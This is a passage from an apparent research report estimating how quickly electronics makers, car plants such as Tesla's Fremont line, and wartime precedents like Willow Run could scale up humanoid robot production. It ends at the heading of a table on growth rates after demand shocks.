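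Lens Technology, a Chinese company best known for phone cover glass, has moved into robot hands through a joint venture with the hand developer 中科慧靈 (Zhongke Huiling). The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reports in *靈巧手成具身智慧新戰場 藍思科技推37關節自由度產品* (2026) that the venture has launched three models and previewed a fourth with 37 independent joint movements, compared with 21 to 23 in most competing hands. The venture's chairman, Zhang Zhengtao, estimates that China shipped nearly 20,000 robot hands in 2025 and will ship nearly 70,000 in 2026, enough for about 35,000 two-handed robots. He also concedes that hands remain expensive, unstable and hard to integrate, and that AI models struggle to control so many joints.

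Durability may be just as hard. The venture claims its hands can make a million movements without a failure. A robot that closes its hand every five seconds, day and night, would reach a million movements in 58 days and about 19 million over the three-year working life in Todd's estimate. The hands may well last beyond the claimed figure, but a phone factory has little experience with parts that must survive that kind of use, because most phone parts hardly move.

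Electronics plants are poorly suited to making a robot's heavy body parts. A thigh gearbox must withstand the shock of each step, so its makers harden the steel and then grind the teeth to within micrometres. The many milling machines that phone plants use to cut aluminium cases can't grind hardened gears. A large casting for a torso or pelvis needs a die-casting press, which the car industry has but phone assemblers mostly lack. High-torque joints need thicker windings, stronger magnets and better cooling than anything in a phone.

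This boundary is already shifting a little. Lens Technology's *2025 Annual Report* lists complete joint modules among the company's robot products, along with head modules, light metal frames, hand modules and six-axis force sensors. A joint module is an actuator in a single housing, and a firm can assemble one using gears cut by a specialist. So electronics firms could take over much of the final assembly of joints and still depend on gear makers. Together, car and electronics plants could supply nearly everything except precision reducers, which neither industry makes in bulk.

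### What contract manufacturers have built so far

Most electronics brands leave assembly to contract manufacturers. Of these, Lens has gone furthest with robots. It shipped more than 10,000 humanoids and robot dogs in 2025, about a tenth of the world total of roughly 97,000 implied by Denain and Rivière's estimates. A large share were probably dogs, since the robot maker Dobot gave Lens an exclusive order for 10,000 of them. Lens says it has delivered thousands of robots and modules for AGIBOT.

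In November 2025 Lens opened a plant in Yong'an with a design capacity of 500,000 humanoids, robot dogs and similar machines a year, plus 10,000 industrial robots. That is ten times the number of humanoids that Counterpoint Research expects to be shipped worldwide in 2026. A month after the opening, Lens delivered its first batch of 600 humanoids, according to *蓝思科技：具身智能业务迈入规模化量产* (2026), a report from Huasheng Online, a news site in Lens's home province. At 600 a month, the plant would make 7,200 a year, or 1.4% of its design capacity. In July 2026 Lens signed up another customer, Shangwei, for a planned line whose first phase would make on the order of ten thousand robots, according to *蓝思科技与上纬新材在WAIC正式签约 达成首期规划万台级机器人的产线合作*, an article in the Chinese financial newspaper Securities Times (证券时报).

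Lens is the closest example of an electronics maker converting to robot production, but it built a new plant for its robots and left its phone plants running. It used its existing skills, customers and suppliers, but not its existing production lines. Lens had a strong incentive to move into robots. In the first half of 2026 its revenue fell 12% and its profit halved, partly because swings in the memory-chip market disrupted demand for devices, 证券时报 reports. The business segment that includes robots grew 47% but brought in only 0.53 billion of Lens's 28.9 billion yuan in revenue, according to Huasheng Online. Lens expects faster growth in the second half of the year but gave no number of robots.

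The bigger contract manufacturers have been slower. Foxconn, the largest, was using just over 10 humanoids in its own Texas plants in October 2026, according to Reuters' *Foxconn working on new tie-up with OpenAI, says no AI bubble* (2026). It also introduced two wheeled models that month, one that lifts and one that bends at the waist to assemble or load. At its annual technology show, Foxconn favored industrial and medical robots over two-legged ones (Liao, *Foxconn charts its own path beyond humanoid robot hype*, 2026).

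Jabil, an American contract manufacturer, agreed in February 2025 to build the Apollo humanoid for Apptronik, a robot company in Austin, Texas. Apptronik says it has built "hundreds" of its newer Apollo 2 and expects production versions from 2027, according to CNA's *Apptronik launches robot training hub, unveils Apollo 2 humanoid robot* (2026). The article doesn't say Jabil built any of the robots made so far. Luxshare, a Chinese assembler of Apple products, grew by 40% in the first half of 2026. Li (2026), in *Luxshare breaks beyond consumer electronics*, attributes the growth to car electronics, communications and data-centre equipment.

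These firms are following demand, which at present is for AI servers. Foxconn's cloud and networking business, which includes servers, made up 51% of its revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and Lens has made server parts one of its main lines. This could weaken the case for converting electronics plants, because AI good enough to run robots would presumably also increase demand for servers. The two booming products would then compete for the same engineers, circuit boards and factory space. The car industry has no comparable product competing for its plants.

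Robot capacity is growing faster than sales. Li (2026), in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1*, argues that Chinese makers have to prove that their robots work reliably and cheaply enough to justify the scale of production. UBTECH designed its Liuzhou plant for more than 10,000 robots a year but sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026. Counterpoint Research reports that UBTECH has raised this year's delivery target for its industrial model to 5,000, from 2,000 to 3,000 previously. If demand suddenly jumped, the idle capacity would shorten the first stage of the response. How much it would help depends on whether "design capacity" means installed machines and trained workers or mostly empty floor space. For a figure like Lens's 500,000, mostly empty floor space seems more likely.

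Electronics makers are also starting to use humanoids. AGIBOT planned to have 100 robots at Longcheer by the third quarter of 2026, and Gasgoo's *AgiBot Deploys Robots on Smartphone Production Lines* (2026) reports that Lens will use dozens to load and unload test stations on its phone-testing lines. This is about the simplest manual job in a phone plant, and the number of robots is very small compared with the companies' workforces.

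### Vacuum cleaners, drones and robot dogs

Robot vacuum cleaners are the best evidence that an electronics-style supply chain can build robots by the million. The world built 16 million drones in 2025, by Denain and Rivière's count, alongside 33 million wheeled robots. Vacuums and drones both combine motors, a battery, sensors and a small computer, and companies assemble them much as they assemble other gadgets. At 30 motors per humanoid, and assuming six per vacuum and four per drone, the two industries use enough motors each year for nearly nine million humanoids.

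The motors in robot vacuums and drones would be wrong for humanoids, as car motors would be. A vacuum moves only its own weight across a floor, and a drone's rotors don't need a precision gearbox. A vacuum that brushes against a chair leg does little harm, whereas an 80 kg humanoid that misjudges a step falls over. A typical vacuum weighs perhaps 4 kg, so all 33 million wheeled robots together weigh about as much as 1.6 million humanoids.

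Their growth has been slow too. Output of wheeled robots doubles about every three and a half years and output of drones every 33 months. iRobot launched its Roomba vacuum in 2002, so the industry has taken more than two decades to reach its present size. But this is weak evidence of how fast factories could grow, because sales depended on how many households wanted a robot vacuum. Buyers who could replace a worker with a machine would order much faster. Ukraine's wartime makers of small drones went from workshops to producing millions of units a year.

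Robot dogs are fewer, but they are more like humanoids because they balance on powered legs. Manufacturers built about 81,000 in 2025, and output has doubled every ten months since 2022. The Chinese company Unitree has about 40% of the market, and Chinese makers now sell basic models for around $1,600, over 90% less than the American pioneer Boston Dynamics charges. These prices show that legged robots can become cheaper, as consumer electronics have. But with 12 leg joints each, 81,000 dogs contain only about a million joints, as many as 32,000 basic humanoids, and a small dog's joints carry far less weight than a humanoid's.

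### Estimates by floor space and workforce

Comparing phone plants with robot plants by floor space, as commentators sometimes do, is much less reliable than comparing car plants with them that way. Phone assemblers spread their work over multi-storey buildings and industrial parks, and outsiders can only guess at the usable area.

Foxconn's iPhone complex in Zhengzhou, in central China, shows the problem. The New York Times reported in 2016 that it covered 2.2 square miles, could employ up to 350,000 people and could make 500,000 phones a day. At that pace all year, between six and seven such complexes could make the world's phones, on about 400 million square feet of land. At Denain and Rivière's density of 0.09 humanoids per square foot, that much land would produce 36 million humanoids a year.

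Nearly every step in this estimate is doubtful. The land includes roads and dormitories, but the factory buildings have several floors. If a third of the area counts as factory floor, the estimate drops to 12 million.

Robot plants also differ in their planned output per square foot. Lens's design capacity is about 0.25 robots per square foot a year, which would give 100 million robots a year, but that figure includes robot dogs and comes from a plant that has hardly begun to fill up. UBTECH's is 0.07. UBTECH designed its plant to make a robot every ten minutes, so making 10,000 would take about 1,700 hours, or roughly one shift a day for most of a year. Running three shifts a day would triple the output per square foot.

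An estimate based on workers avoids the question of land. At Zhengzhou's ratio of workers to phones, making the world's phones would take about 2.3 million people. If each built 20 robots a year, as Agility plans for RoboFab, annual output would be 46 million. This estimate combines a newspaper's peak figures from 2016 with a plan for a small plant in Oregon, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of three either way. Even so, tens of millions seems more plausible than the three million estimated from phone tonnage, provided other industries supply the robots' legs.

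## How long it takes to retool a plant

All of these totals describe plants that have finished switching to robot production. Retooling a plant means replacing its machines, fixtures and programs so that it can make a different product. Carmakers do this on a smaller scale whenever they replace a model. Estimates of how long retooling takes vary widely, partly because they cover different periods. Some count only the months when the plant makes nothing, while others include the planning beforehand or the slow rise in output afterwards.

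### The steps in order

Engineers first freeze the design, which means they stop changing any part that a tool has to shape or hold. A fixture that grips a robot's thigh casting for drilling fits only that casting. If the designers later move a bolt hole, someone has to alter the fixture, the drilling program and the gauge that checks the hole. Firms in a hurry often order tools before the design is settled and accept that they will have to rework some of them.

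The firm then orders its equipment. It can often get conveyors and small robot arms quickly, but toolmakers build fixtures, grippers and test stands to order, which can take months. The old line can keep running during the wait, so the plant loses no output at this step. A firm that orders early can have much of its new equipment on hand when the old line stops.

Next, crews strip out the old line. On an April 2026 earnings call (transcribed in Alvarez 2026, *FULL TRANSCRIPT*), Musk explained how Tesla was doing this in Fremont. A car line begins with battery cells, motors and small parts and ends with final assembly. Once a plant has made enough motors for its last cars, it can remove the motor line while workers are still assembling those cars. Tesla therefore dismantled the small-parts lines first and final assembly last, since only final assembly has to stay until the last car is built.

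Crews then bolt down the new machines, connect power and data, and load the programs. They also have to qualify each machine by running it until measurements show that it makes good parts every time. A press that pushes bearings into joint housings might have to do several hundred in a row within tolerance before anyone approves it. Toolmakers can do some of this testing before shipping, but crews can test the machines together as a line only in the plant.

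Denain and Rivière think most jobs in a robot factory don't need very advanced skills, so workers could train while the plant is still being built. Having AI direct the workers would shorten the training.

The ramp is the period after the first units are built, when output climbs towards the planned rate. Musk told investors that Optimus has about 10,000 unique items and that output would move only as fast as the "least lucky, slowest, dumbest part" among them. If each item independently has a 99.99% chance of being available and usable on a given day, the chance that all 10,000 are ready is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. If each item has a 99.9% chance, an average of ten items are missing or faulty each day, and the chance that all are ready is about 1 in 22,000. Real plants do better because they keep spare stock and can build a robot with a part missing and add it later. Still, most of a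 ramp is spent finding the few items that are holding up the rest.

Good AI would probably help most with design, programming the robot arms and scheduling the crews. It would help less with cutting tool steel, removing old machines and wiring new ones. A firm can speed up this physical work with more people and shifts, but floor space limits how many crews can work at once.

### What a robot maker can keep

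A plant that changes from one car to another keeps most of its expensive equipment. The stamping presses stay but get new dies. The robot arms in the body shop are general-purpose, so they need only new grippers and programs. The paint shop can coat almost any shell that fits through it. A switch from petrol to electric cars also needs new stations for the battery and motor, but the plant still makes a large welded steel body.

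A humanoid has no such shell, so a robot maker would keep the building and its services but have little use for the presses or the paint shop. The owner would have to either leave them in place and lose the floor space or spend time removing them. Large presses stand on deep foundations, so removing them is a construction job. Some of the plant's robot arms can be reused, although an arm that moves car floors is too big and imprecise to press a bearing into a humanoid's wrist. It could still lift torsos between stations or load other machines.

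People disagree about how much of the electric-car supply chain can be used for robots. Gasgoo's *Musk's Next Card* claims that the robot's batteries, motors, controls and cooling come almost entirely from existing electric-car suppliers. But TechSpot's *Tesla temporarily halts mass production of Optimus robots citing design challenges* quotes Musk as saying that Tesla tried existing motors, actuators and sensors, and that nothing worked "for a humanoid robot at any price". Dolphin Research's notes on Tesla's July 2026 call report that nearly all the parts are new and that Tesla has to make them itself or build up suppliers from scratch.

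Musk has a motive to stress the difficulty, since it excuses missed targets, but he also knows much more about the parts than Gasgoo does. Even Gasgoo concedes that the supply of reducers, torque sensors and robot hands is nowhere near the scale of the car-parts industry.

Car-parts suppliers may adapt to robot production more easily than their existing products. In September 2026 Tesla certified Tuopu, Joyson and Sanhua, which also sell parts to carmakers, to mass-produce Optimus components, according to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*. The three companies can presumably use their buildings, engineers and some of their machine tools for the new work, even if none of their car parts fit the robot.

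### Converting a plant or building a new one

Denain and Rivière estimate that fully retooling an American assembly plant takes 6 to 10 months. Their example is Ford's 3-million-square-foot plant in Louisville, Kentucky, which they say was converted from petrol to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months.

The 8 to 10 months that Denain and Rivière report for Ford's Louisville plant must have been a plan, although they give it in the past tense. The plant made petrol SUVs until December 2025, so the conversion was only about four months old when their report came out in April 2026. Ford had announced in August 2025 that Louisville would build a mid-size electric pickup, to be launched in 2027. Counted from that announcement, the project would take at least 16 months to deliver a truck, even if everything went well. Ford is also replacing one vehicle with another, so it can reuse equipment that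 a robot maker would have no use for.

The fastest greenfield plant Denain and Rivière cite is Tesla's Shanghai factory, which went from groundbreaking to trial car production in 8 months. They estimate 6 to 9 months for a Chinese plant when demand is enormous and money is not a constraint, though 10 to 12 months is more common. In most Western countries they expect two years or more.

One reason Shanghai was a favourable case is that Tesla had been building the Model 3 in California for more than a year before work began there, so it was copying a known product and a working process. A firm that built a humanoid plant in eight months would still have to sort out the product. Trial production is also an early milestone, reached once the line can make some cars.

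In the West, converting a plant takes 6 to 10 months and building one takes at least 24, so converting saves at least 14 months. In China, the fastest new plants take about as long to build as an American plant takes to convert, though 10 to 12 months is more typical. Compared with a typical new plant, converting would save up to six months if Chinese conversions take as long as American ones. Chinese conversions might be quicker, but Denain and Rivière give no figure for them and conclude only that the advantage seems smaller there.

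The likely reason is that a conversion skips the site work, permits, grid connection and building construction, which take a long time in the West and much less in China. Converted and newly built plants both need a new production line, and Denain and Rivière regard setting up the line as the more important part of making a factory. So the shortest possible time in both China and the West seems to be the roughly six months it takes to install the line and get it working.

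This weakens the case for conversion in China, where robot production is strongest. Chinese companies shipped more than 97% of the world's humanoids in the first half of 2026, by TechNode's count, and China builds about a third of the world's vehicles. A Chinese firm that converted a car plant would lose that plant's car output and might start making robots only a few months sooner than if it built a new plant. Consistent with these figures, Lens built a new plant for its robots and kept its phone lines. Conversion makes a big difference mainly to American and European firms, which would otherwise wait two years for new capacity.

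New plants would also have to make most of the robots at very high levels of output. At Denain and Rivière's density of 0.09 humanoids per square foot, making 300 million robots a year would take 3.3 billion square feet, nearly four times the floor space of all the world's car plants. By their ratios, that would mean building 600 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with about 1.2 million construction workers. China's building industry already employs tens of millions of people. Converted car plants could make 300 million robots a year only at densities closer to Tesla's target for Fremont.

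### Tesla's conversion at Fremont

Tesla's Fremont plant appears to have the only car line that anyone has converted to making humanoid robots so far. Musk announced the switch from the Model S and Model X to Optimus on 28 January 2026, when Fortune called the robot "still largely experimental". The City of Fremont's *Fremont Tesla Factory Chosen as Location for Optimus Manufacturing Line* (2026) said that evening that mass production of the Model 3 and Model Y would continue there. Tesla was therefore converting only part of a running plant, which is easier than converting a whole one because the site keeps its staff, services and most of its income.

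The last Model S and Model X left the line on 9 May 2026, according to EVXL's *Tesla Builds Last Model S And Model X At Fremont* (2026). Tesla then took 46 days to remove the assembly line, as Dnistran reported in *See How Tesla Tore Down The Model S Factory To Build Robots*. The 46 days don't include all the work on the upstream lines, which Tesla was already dismantling in April. Tesla said in its *Q2 2026 Update* (July 2026) that it was installing the first Optimus lines and expected to start production soon.

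On 21 October Tesla announced that production had begun on its "high-volume lines" in Fremont and that the robots made there were its first of production quality. ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026) reproduces the announcement. Production may have begun days or weeks earlier, so the intervals below are upper limits.

| Counting from | Time until Tesla announced the start of production |
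|---|---|
| Start of the pilot line, November 2025 | 11 to 12 months |
| Announcement of the conversion, 28 January 2026 | just under 9 months |
| Last Model S and Model X, 9 May 2026 | about 5.5 months |
| Removal of the old assembly line, late June or early July 2026 | 3.5 to 4 months |

The 5.5-month figure is the one comparable to Denain and Rivière's 6 to 10 months, and it is slightly shorter than their fastest case. It supports the claim that a car line can switch to robots in well under a year. Musk had hoped for a faster switch. In April he forecast a start in late July or August, and he called four months from the last car to a working robot line "an insanely fast speed". Tesla missed that forecast by about 7 to 12 weeks but met the goal he had given investors in October 2025, which was to start by the end of 2026.

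Retooling also takes preparation. Tesla had been running a pilot line since November 2025, Gasgoo reports, so it had already tried out much of the process by the time the old line was removed. A carmaker with no robot of its own would have to license a design and learn how to assemble it. In the forecasters' scenario, a working robot would already exist, and its maker could hand over the plans along with AI instructions for building it. That would save a lot of the preparation time, but probably not all of it, because fixtures would still have to match each plant's machines and floor.

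### Robots built at Fremont so far

Tesla has not published how many robots it has built. Its October report gives neither a production count nor a price, and lists Fremont as in its initial ramp and the Optimus site in Texas as under construction, according to Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026). The column for Fremont's Optimus capacity was blank, according to 易's *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (2026), published on the Chinese technology site Huxiu. By contrast, Tesla listed a capacity of more than 125,000 a year for the Cybercab, its driverless taxi, in the quarter it started production.

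Teslarati reports that Musk told investors most of the equipment for making a million robots a year was already in Fremont. The Russian article *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026) reports him saying that crews had already installed it. Tesla still had to debug about 10,000 components and production details on the line.

A finished line may still run well below its capacity. Tesla lists a capacity of more than 125,000 vehicles a year for its Cybertruck line, but in the second quarter of 2026 it built only 8,822 vehicles other than the Model 3 and Model Y. That is a yearly rate of about 35,000, and some of those were the last Model S and Model X cars. Weak sales may explain most of the gap. A robot that could do any factory job would have no trouble finding buyers, but its maker would still have to raise the line's output to capacity.

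*Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) gives the best production figures, which come from The Information, a technology news site. Tesla built a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter and several hundred a week in August. Managers want an automated line that can make more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year, and eventually 20,000. If several hundred means 300 to 500, and Tesla held that pace until the end of October, it built between 4,000 and 7,000 robots in the first ten months of 2026. This guess is based on an anonymous account, but it is probably right to within a factor of two.

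Several hundred a week is about 2% of the planned rate. Musk said in October that reaching 20,000 a week would take at least another year, and ETV Bharat gives his target as the end of 2027. Meeting that target would require a fiftyfold increase in about 16 months. Output would have to double every 2.8 months, more than twice as fast as worldwide humanoid output has grown since 2022. That may be possible for a single line, since Figure raised its rate 24-fold in under four months, but Figure started from one robot a day.

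If output climbed steadily to 20,000 a week by the end of 2027, Tesla would have built about 350,000 robots by then, a little over a third of the line's planned annual capacity. Musk, however, expects output to grow slowly at first. The whole process, from the last car to full speed, would take nearly 20 months, and retooling would take only about a quarter of that time. The length of the ramp therefore affects the lag more than whether the conversion took four months or six.

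Tesla also plans to use its first robots to train others. In its "Optimus Academy", 10,000 to 20,000 robots will practise tasks to teach the AI, Teslarati reports. At 400 robots a week, making the first 10,000 would take about six months. The robots already in Tesla's factories work in supervised areas on specific programmed tasks, according to Lambert. So far the production ramp has added very few robots that do useful work.

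### Design, software and tooling as causes of delay

Tesla's biggest delays came before it started converting a plant. In January 2025 Musk predicted about 10,000 robots for that year, according to Electrek, but by March the target was at least 5,000, according to heise online's *Optimus Bot*. By the end of May Tesla had parts for 1,200 robots and had finished close to 1,000, DIGITIMES reported. It then paused production for a redesign because the joint motors overheated, the transmissions wore out early and the battery didn't last long enough. DIGITIMES expected the redesign to take about two months.

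The hands were a bigger problem. Sherwood News' *Tesla's mission-critical Optimus project is reportedly falling behind schedule* describes many of the robots sitting without hands or forearms while engineers worked on the fingers. One missing part kept Tesla from finishing robots it could otherwise build. In January 2026 Musk admitted that no Optimus was doing useful work in Tesla's factories, Electrek reports.

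None of this involved retooling, because Fremont kept making the Model S and Model X throughout. Tesla needed a working robot before it needed a bigger production line.

It is less clear why production started later in 2026 than Musk forecast in April. Clearing the floor and installing the lines may have taken longer than he hoped. The design was also late. Tesla had meant to show the latest version of the robot in February or March, according to Axios' *Hyundai plans 30,000 humanoid robots a year for factories by 2028*. In April Musk said it would probably appear around the middle of the year, explaining that some cosmetic elements weren't finished and that he wanted to keep competitors from copying it. If the design was still changing in the spring, that could easily have delayed the tools in the summer.

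On the estimates above, Tesla would have passed 5,000 robots in the autumn of 2026, around ten months after its target date. Even if tooling caused the whole slip of 7 to 12 weeks, it would account for at most about a quarter of that delay, and design problems would account for most of the rest. This comparison is rough because it depends on a leaked production figure and on a target that may never have been realistic.

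The problems Lambert describes since the line started include a design fault (fragile hands), a process fault (misaligned parts on the line) and suppliers who can't hold their quality at volume. Musk does not expect to deliver robots to other companies until around the end of 2027, by which time Tesla hopes to have improved the AI, the reliability and the service life. The robots it is building now aren't the version it intends to sell, which still has to pass stricter durability tests. Tesla thus started its line before it had frozen the commercial design, and it will presumably have to rework some of its tools.

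The conversion argument assumes AI good enough to control the robots, so software delays would mostly disappear and much of the Optimus Academy might be unnecessary. The hardware faults would remain, although very capable AI could probably find them and propose fixes much faster than Tesla's staff do.

Durability testing is harder to speed up. At normal speed, a gear meant to last three years takes three years to wear out. Engineers shorten the test by running parts faster, hotter and under heavier loads, and by testing hundreds at once, but harsher tests can cause failures that would never happen in normal use, or miss ones that would. A maker could also skip the long tests, sell robots with unproven joints and replace those that break. That might be sensible if each robot earns back its cost in a few months, but a design fault would then affect every robot already in use.

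Fremont supports the forecasters' estimates of retooling time, but it gives less support to the rest of their forecasts. A company can convert a car line to a robot line in about half a year if it already has a robot, a pilot line and several billion dollars to spend. It is still unknown how soon the line will then make robots in the planned numbers.

### Hyundai and other carmakers

Hyundai owns Boston Dynamics, which makes the Atlas humanoid robot. According to Axios, Hyundai announced in January 2026 that it would build 30,000 Atlas robots a year by 2028 at its Metaplant near Savannah, Georgia, where it makes electric and hybrid cars. It plans to use the robots in its own factories, first to sort parts for the assembly line in 2028 and then to assemble components by 2030.

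Axios mentions no car line that Hyundai would close to make room for robots. Hyundai's US investment plan also includes more vehicle production in Georgia, so the company looks more likely to add a line than to convert one. It plans to reach its target two to three years after the announcement, which is about what Denain and Rivière expect for new capacity in the West. The planned rate of 30,000 robots a year is fewer than 600 a week, roughly what Tesla may already have been making in Fremont in August 2026. Hyundai seems to have sized the plan to its own factories' needs and to how fast it thinks Atlas can learn new jobs, so the plan gives little idea of how fast the company could build robots if demand were unlimited.

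Some other carmakers are testing robots built by outside companies. BMW has tested Figure's humanoids at its plant in South Carolina, and Mercedes-Benz has bought a stake in Apptronik and is testing its robots in Germany. Neither has announced plans to convert a car line to building them. XPeng, a Chinese electric carmaker, said in November 2025 that it aimed to mass-produce its own humanoid, IRON, by the end of 2026. The choice between converting a line and building a new one matters less for XPeng than for Tesla, since by Denain and Rivière's figures a new plant in China could open almost as soon as a converted one.

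## Wartime and emergency conversions as precedents

Tesla appears to be the only carmaker that has given up a car line for humanoids, so the forecasters rely on an older and much larger case, the American car companies' switch to weapons in the Second World War. Shulman, Todd and Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, all mention it. Shulman told Patel that the switch took several years, and Todd writes of a matter of years. Two chapters on aircraft production in the official history of the US Army Air Forces support these timescales. But much of the output came from new factories, and the work began well before the car lines stopped.

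### The end of civilian car production

In January 1942, a few weeks after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the US government froze car sales and set up a War Production Board to direct industry, according to *The Auto Industry Goes to War*. The board stopped production of passenger cars and light trucks after 31 January, according to the official chapter *Expansion of Aircraft Production*. Ford built its last V-8 on 10 February, according to The Henry Ford's museum page *Workers Celebrate Last Ford V-8 Car*. By June the industry had finished most of its conversion and was using about 66% of its machine tools for war work.

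Five months is very fast, but the industry had been preparing for about two years. Large British and French aircraft orders in 1939 and 1940 roughly quadrupled American capacity for aircraft engines and may have brought the wartime peak forward by as much as a year. In May 1940 President Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes a year, but buying almost stopped over the summer. Seven weeks after Congress voted $400 million for 4,000 planes, the War Department had signed contracts for only 33. Manufacturers objected to an 8% cap on profits and wanted to write off new factories against tax over five years instead of the 16 to 20 years they expected under existing law. Congress conceded both points in October.

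The carmakers held out longer because they were having their best years since 1929, and none would give up car production while its competitors kept selling. To bring them into munitions production, the government paid for most of the new plants and tools it needed. From August 1941 it also limited how many cars they could make, mainly to save metal and rubber for weapons. When the war reached the United States that December, the car companies had a $4 billion munitions program, but more than half of the munitions they had delivered that year were military vehicles and parts, which needed little conversion. None of the combat-aircraft plants that the government had authorized since June 1940 had yet produced a plane.

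The car industry took about 25 months from Roosevelt's call in May 1940 to reach its position of June 1942. If AI suddenly became good enough to run robots, a robot program would probably start from a position closer to that of May 1940 than that of January 1942. Tesla's lines in Fremont and the half-empty Chinese robot plants would provide some preparation, roughly as British and French orders did for the car industry.

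### What the carmakers converted and what they built

In the winter of 1940–41, Walter Reuther of the United Automobile Workers proposed using the car industry's idle capacity to build 500 fighter planes a day. The carmakers said that only 10 or 15% of their machine tools could make munitions, while union leaders and the toolmakers said 50%. The 66% in use by June 1942 was more than either side had claimed. This is some evidence against trusting owners who say that their plants can't convert. However, the 66% is a share of tools, including those that made trucks, and doesn't measure output, so it can't be compared directly with Todd's 50% conversion efficiency.

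Reuther was too optimistic in other ways. Bombers were scarcer than fighters by then. *Debate; Reuther Plan*, a document on the Wayne State University library site, calls his daily production figure ridiculous because Detroit lacked key tools and skills. When Ford began making Pratt & Whitney aircraft engines in 1941, the first test runs showed that car workers struggled with the tighter tolerances.

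Car plants also lacked the floor space and headroom for assembling large aircraft, so most of that work took place in new buildings. Twelve big prewar aircraft plants, greatly enlarged, produced more than half of the airframe weight (the weight of aircraft without their engines and equipment) between 1940 and 1944. Outside the aircraft industry, only Ford and a division of General Motors assembled planes on a large scale.

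The carmakers contributed more to engines, and those making them under license produced over half of the horsepower delivered during the war. But many of the engine plants were new, including ones built by Ford, Buick, Studebaker and Chevrolet. Dodge's engine plant in Chicago had 6.4 million square feet of floor space, as much as the entire aircraft-engine industry had at the start of 1941. Chrysler also built a new tank factory in Warren, Michigan, in ten months and began shipping by September 1941, according to WardsAuto. The clearest conversions were at General Motors divisions that switched from making spark plugs, refrigerators and steering gear to making Browning machine guns.

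A humanoid is small enough to fit on a car assembly line, so the headroom problem would not arise. The wartime record is more encouraging for engines and parts, where car companies learned to make unfamiliar precision products in bulk. This suggests that their engine and gearbox shops might eventually make robot joints, although the shops that made aircraft engines first needed much new machinery.

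### How long the plants took

*Expansion of Aircraft Production* gives average times from the start of a project to full operation:

| Project | Average months |
|---|---|
| New assembly plant | 31, of which 18 to the first acceptable aircraft |
| Switching a working aircraft plant to another type of plane | 28 |
| New engine plant | 23 |
| Converting a car-engine factory to aircraft engines | about 23 |
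| Expanding a working plant | 21 |

Converting an engine factory took as long as building a new one, because toolmakers needed about as long to make the special machinery as builders needed to put up a factory. This matches Denain and Rivière's view of modern plants. The chapter adds that conversion was usually quicker overall. Plants that switched from one plane to another also lost much less than 28 months of output, because they were still making the old type while they started on the new one.

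In 1940 Time reported that carmakers would need 12 to 18 months to build and staff new plants and reach quantity production, which proved too short for assembly plants. William Knudsen, who left his job as head of General Motors to run the production effort, was more realistic. According to the history writer Samantha Quigley, he expected 18 months to get the tools in place and another 18 to reach peak output. Most of the new aircraft plants reached full operation in 1943, about three years after he began.

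Fremont took about half a year to go from the last car to the first robot, much less than any of these averages. But the wartime figures measure the time to full production, which Tesla is still far from reaching.

### Willow Run

Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run, near Ypsilanti in Michigan, was a new factory on a new site, paid for by the government, though it is often cited as the great example of a carmaker's conversion. Ford brought its managers, engineers and methods, but no existing car line. It licensed the B-24 bomber from Consolidated, the aircraft company that designed it.

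Construction of Ford's B-24 plant began in April 1941, according to the history site Michiganology, and Ford delivered its first complete bomber 17 months later, in September 1942. Output peaked at 428 bombers in August 1944, 23 months after that first delivery. The plant did so badly before then that army officials suggested a government takeover in September 1943. *Expansion of Aircraft Production* attributes the trouble to the difficulty of adapting the B-24 to mass production and to causes outside Ford's control.

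Michiganology credits Ford's Willow Run plant with a bomber an hour by the end of 1943 and 8,685 bombers in total, including 1,893 kits that other companies assembled. But Ford had delivered only 1,315 complete bombers by the end of 1943, an average of about 80 a month. A bomber an hour better fits the plant's peak in August 1944, if it ran about 16 hours a day. The plant still succeeded in the end, making about a twelfth of the country's airframe weight in 1944, more than any other plant.

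Ford was probably the world's most experienced mass producer and had a working design, but it still needed almost two years to get from the first bomber to peak output. Under Musk's target, Tesla would have to do the same in about 14 months with a robot that nobody has mass-produced.

Mass production works best when the design stays fixed, but combat kept revealing faults in the planes and new needs. The army therefore kept building the standard model and refitted finished planes at separate modification centers. *The Production Record*, the second official chapter, reports 28 of these centers over the war, with more than 45,000 workers at the peak. Robot makers could fix many faults by updating software, but they might have to refit finished robots in a similar way if the gears in a hand wore out early.

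### Tools, money and managers

The government provided 89% of the $3.84 billion invested in aircraft plants between 1940 and 1945, mostly through the Defense Plant Corporation, a public agency that typically built a factory and leased it to a private company. If the war ended early, the government would be left with the empty building, so manufacturers no longer faced the risk that had made them refuse contracts in 1940.

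The air forces' sponsored projects spent 61% of their money on machinery and equipment and 35% on buildings. Machine tools, powered machines that cut or shape metal, were the largest single item. In August 1940 the War Department let manufacturers order tools before they had signed production contracts, so that the long wait for delivery could start sooner. *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* (Gropman, 1996), a study from the US National Defense University, estimates that machine-tool output grew more than sixfold during the war. By the middle of 1943 there was a large surplus of tools.

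Planning was often poor. Gropman reports that a military board estimated an army of four million would need 25,000 tons of copper in its first two years of war, when the real requirement was nearly a million tons. An AI that kept track of every part could presumably avoid errors of that size.

AI direction of labor could relieve a shortage of managers and engineers, which *The Production Record* describes as among the most serious wartime problems. The five leading airframe companies grew from an average of 3,500 employees each at the end of 1938 to over 100,000 at the end of 1943, with only a small core of experienced people to run the expansion. Assembly lines solved part of the labor problem by breaking skilled work into jobs that new recruits could learn. AI direction would further reduce the skill that workers need.

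The forecasters have good reason to expect a faster conversion than in the 1940s, because good AI would supply the managers, engineers and instructors who were scarce then. It would help less with the special machinery, which set the 23-month pace for converted engine factories, because somebody still has to cast, grind and assemble each machine. If better management and training saved several months and the machinery took as long as before, the total might fall from about two years to a year and a half. That is a guess, and much depends on how far modern, programmable machine tools reduce the need for special ones.

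### Growth rates before and after a shock

Denain and Rivière use wartime cases to estimate how much a demand shock, a sudden large rise in the quantity buyers want, speeds up growth. For each case they give yearly output multipliers for before and after the shock. A multiplier of 1.0 means output was flat, and 2.0 means it doubled every year. The last two columns of the table are this report's own calculations.

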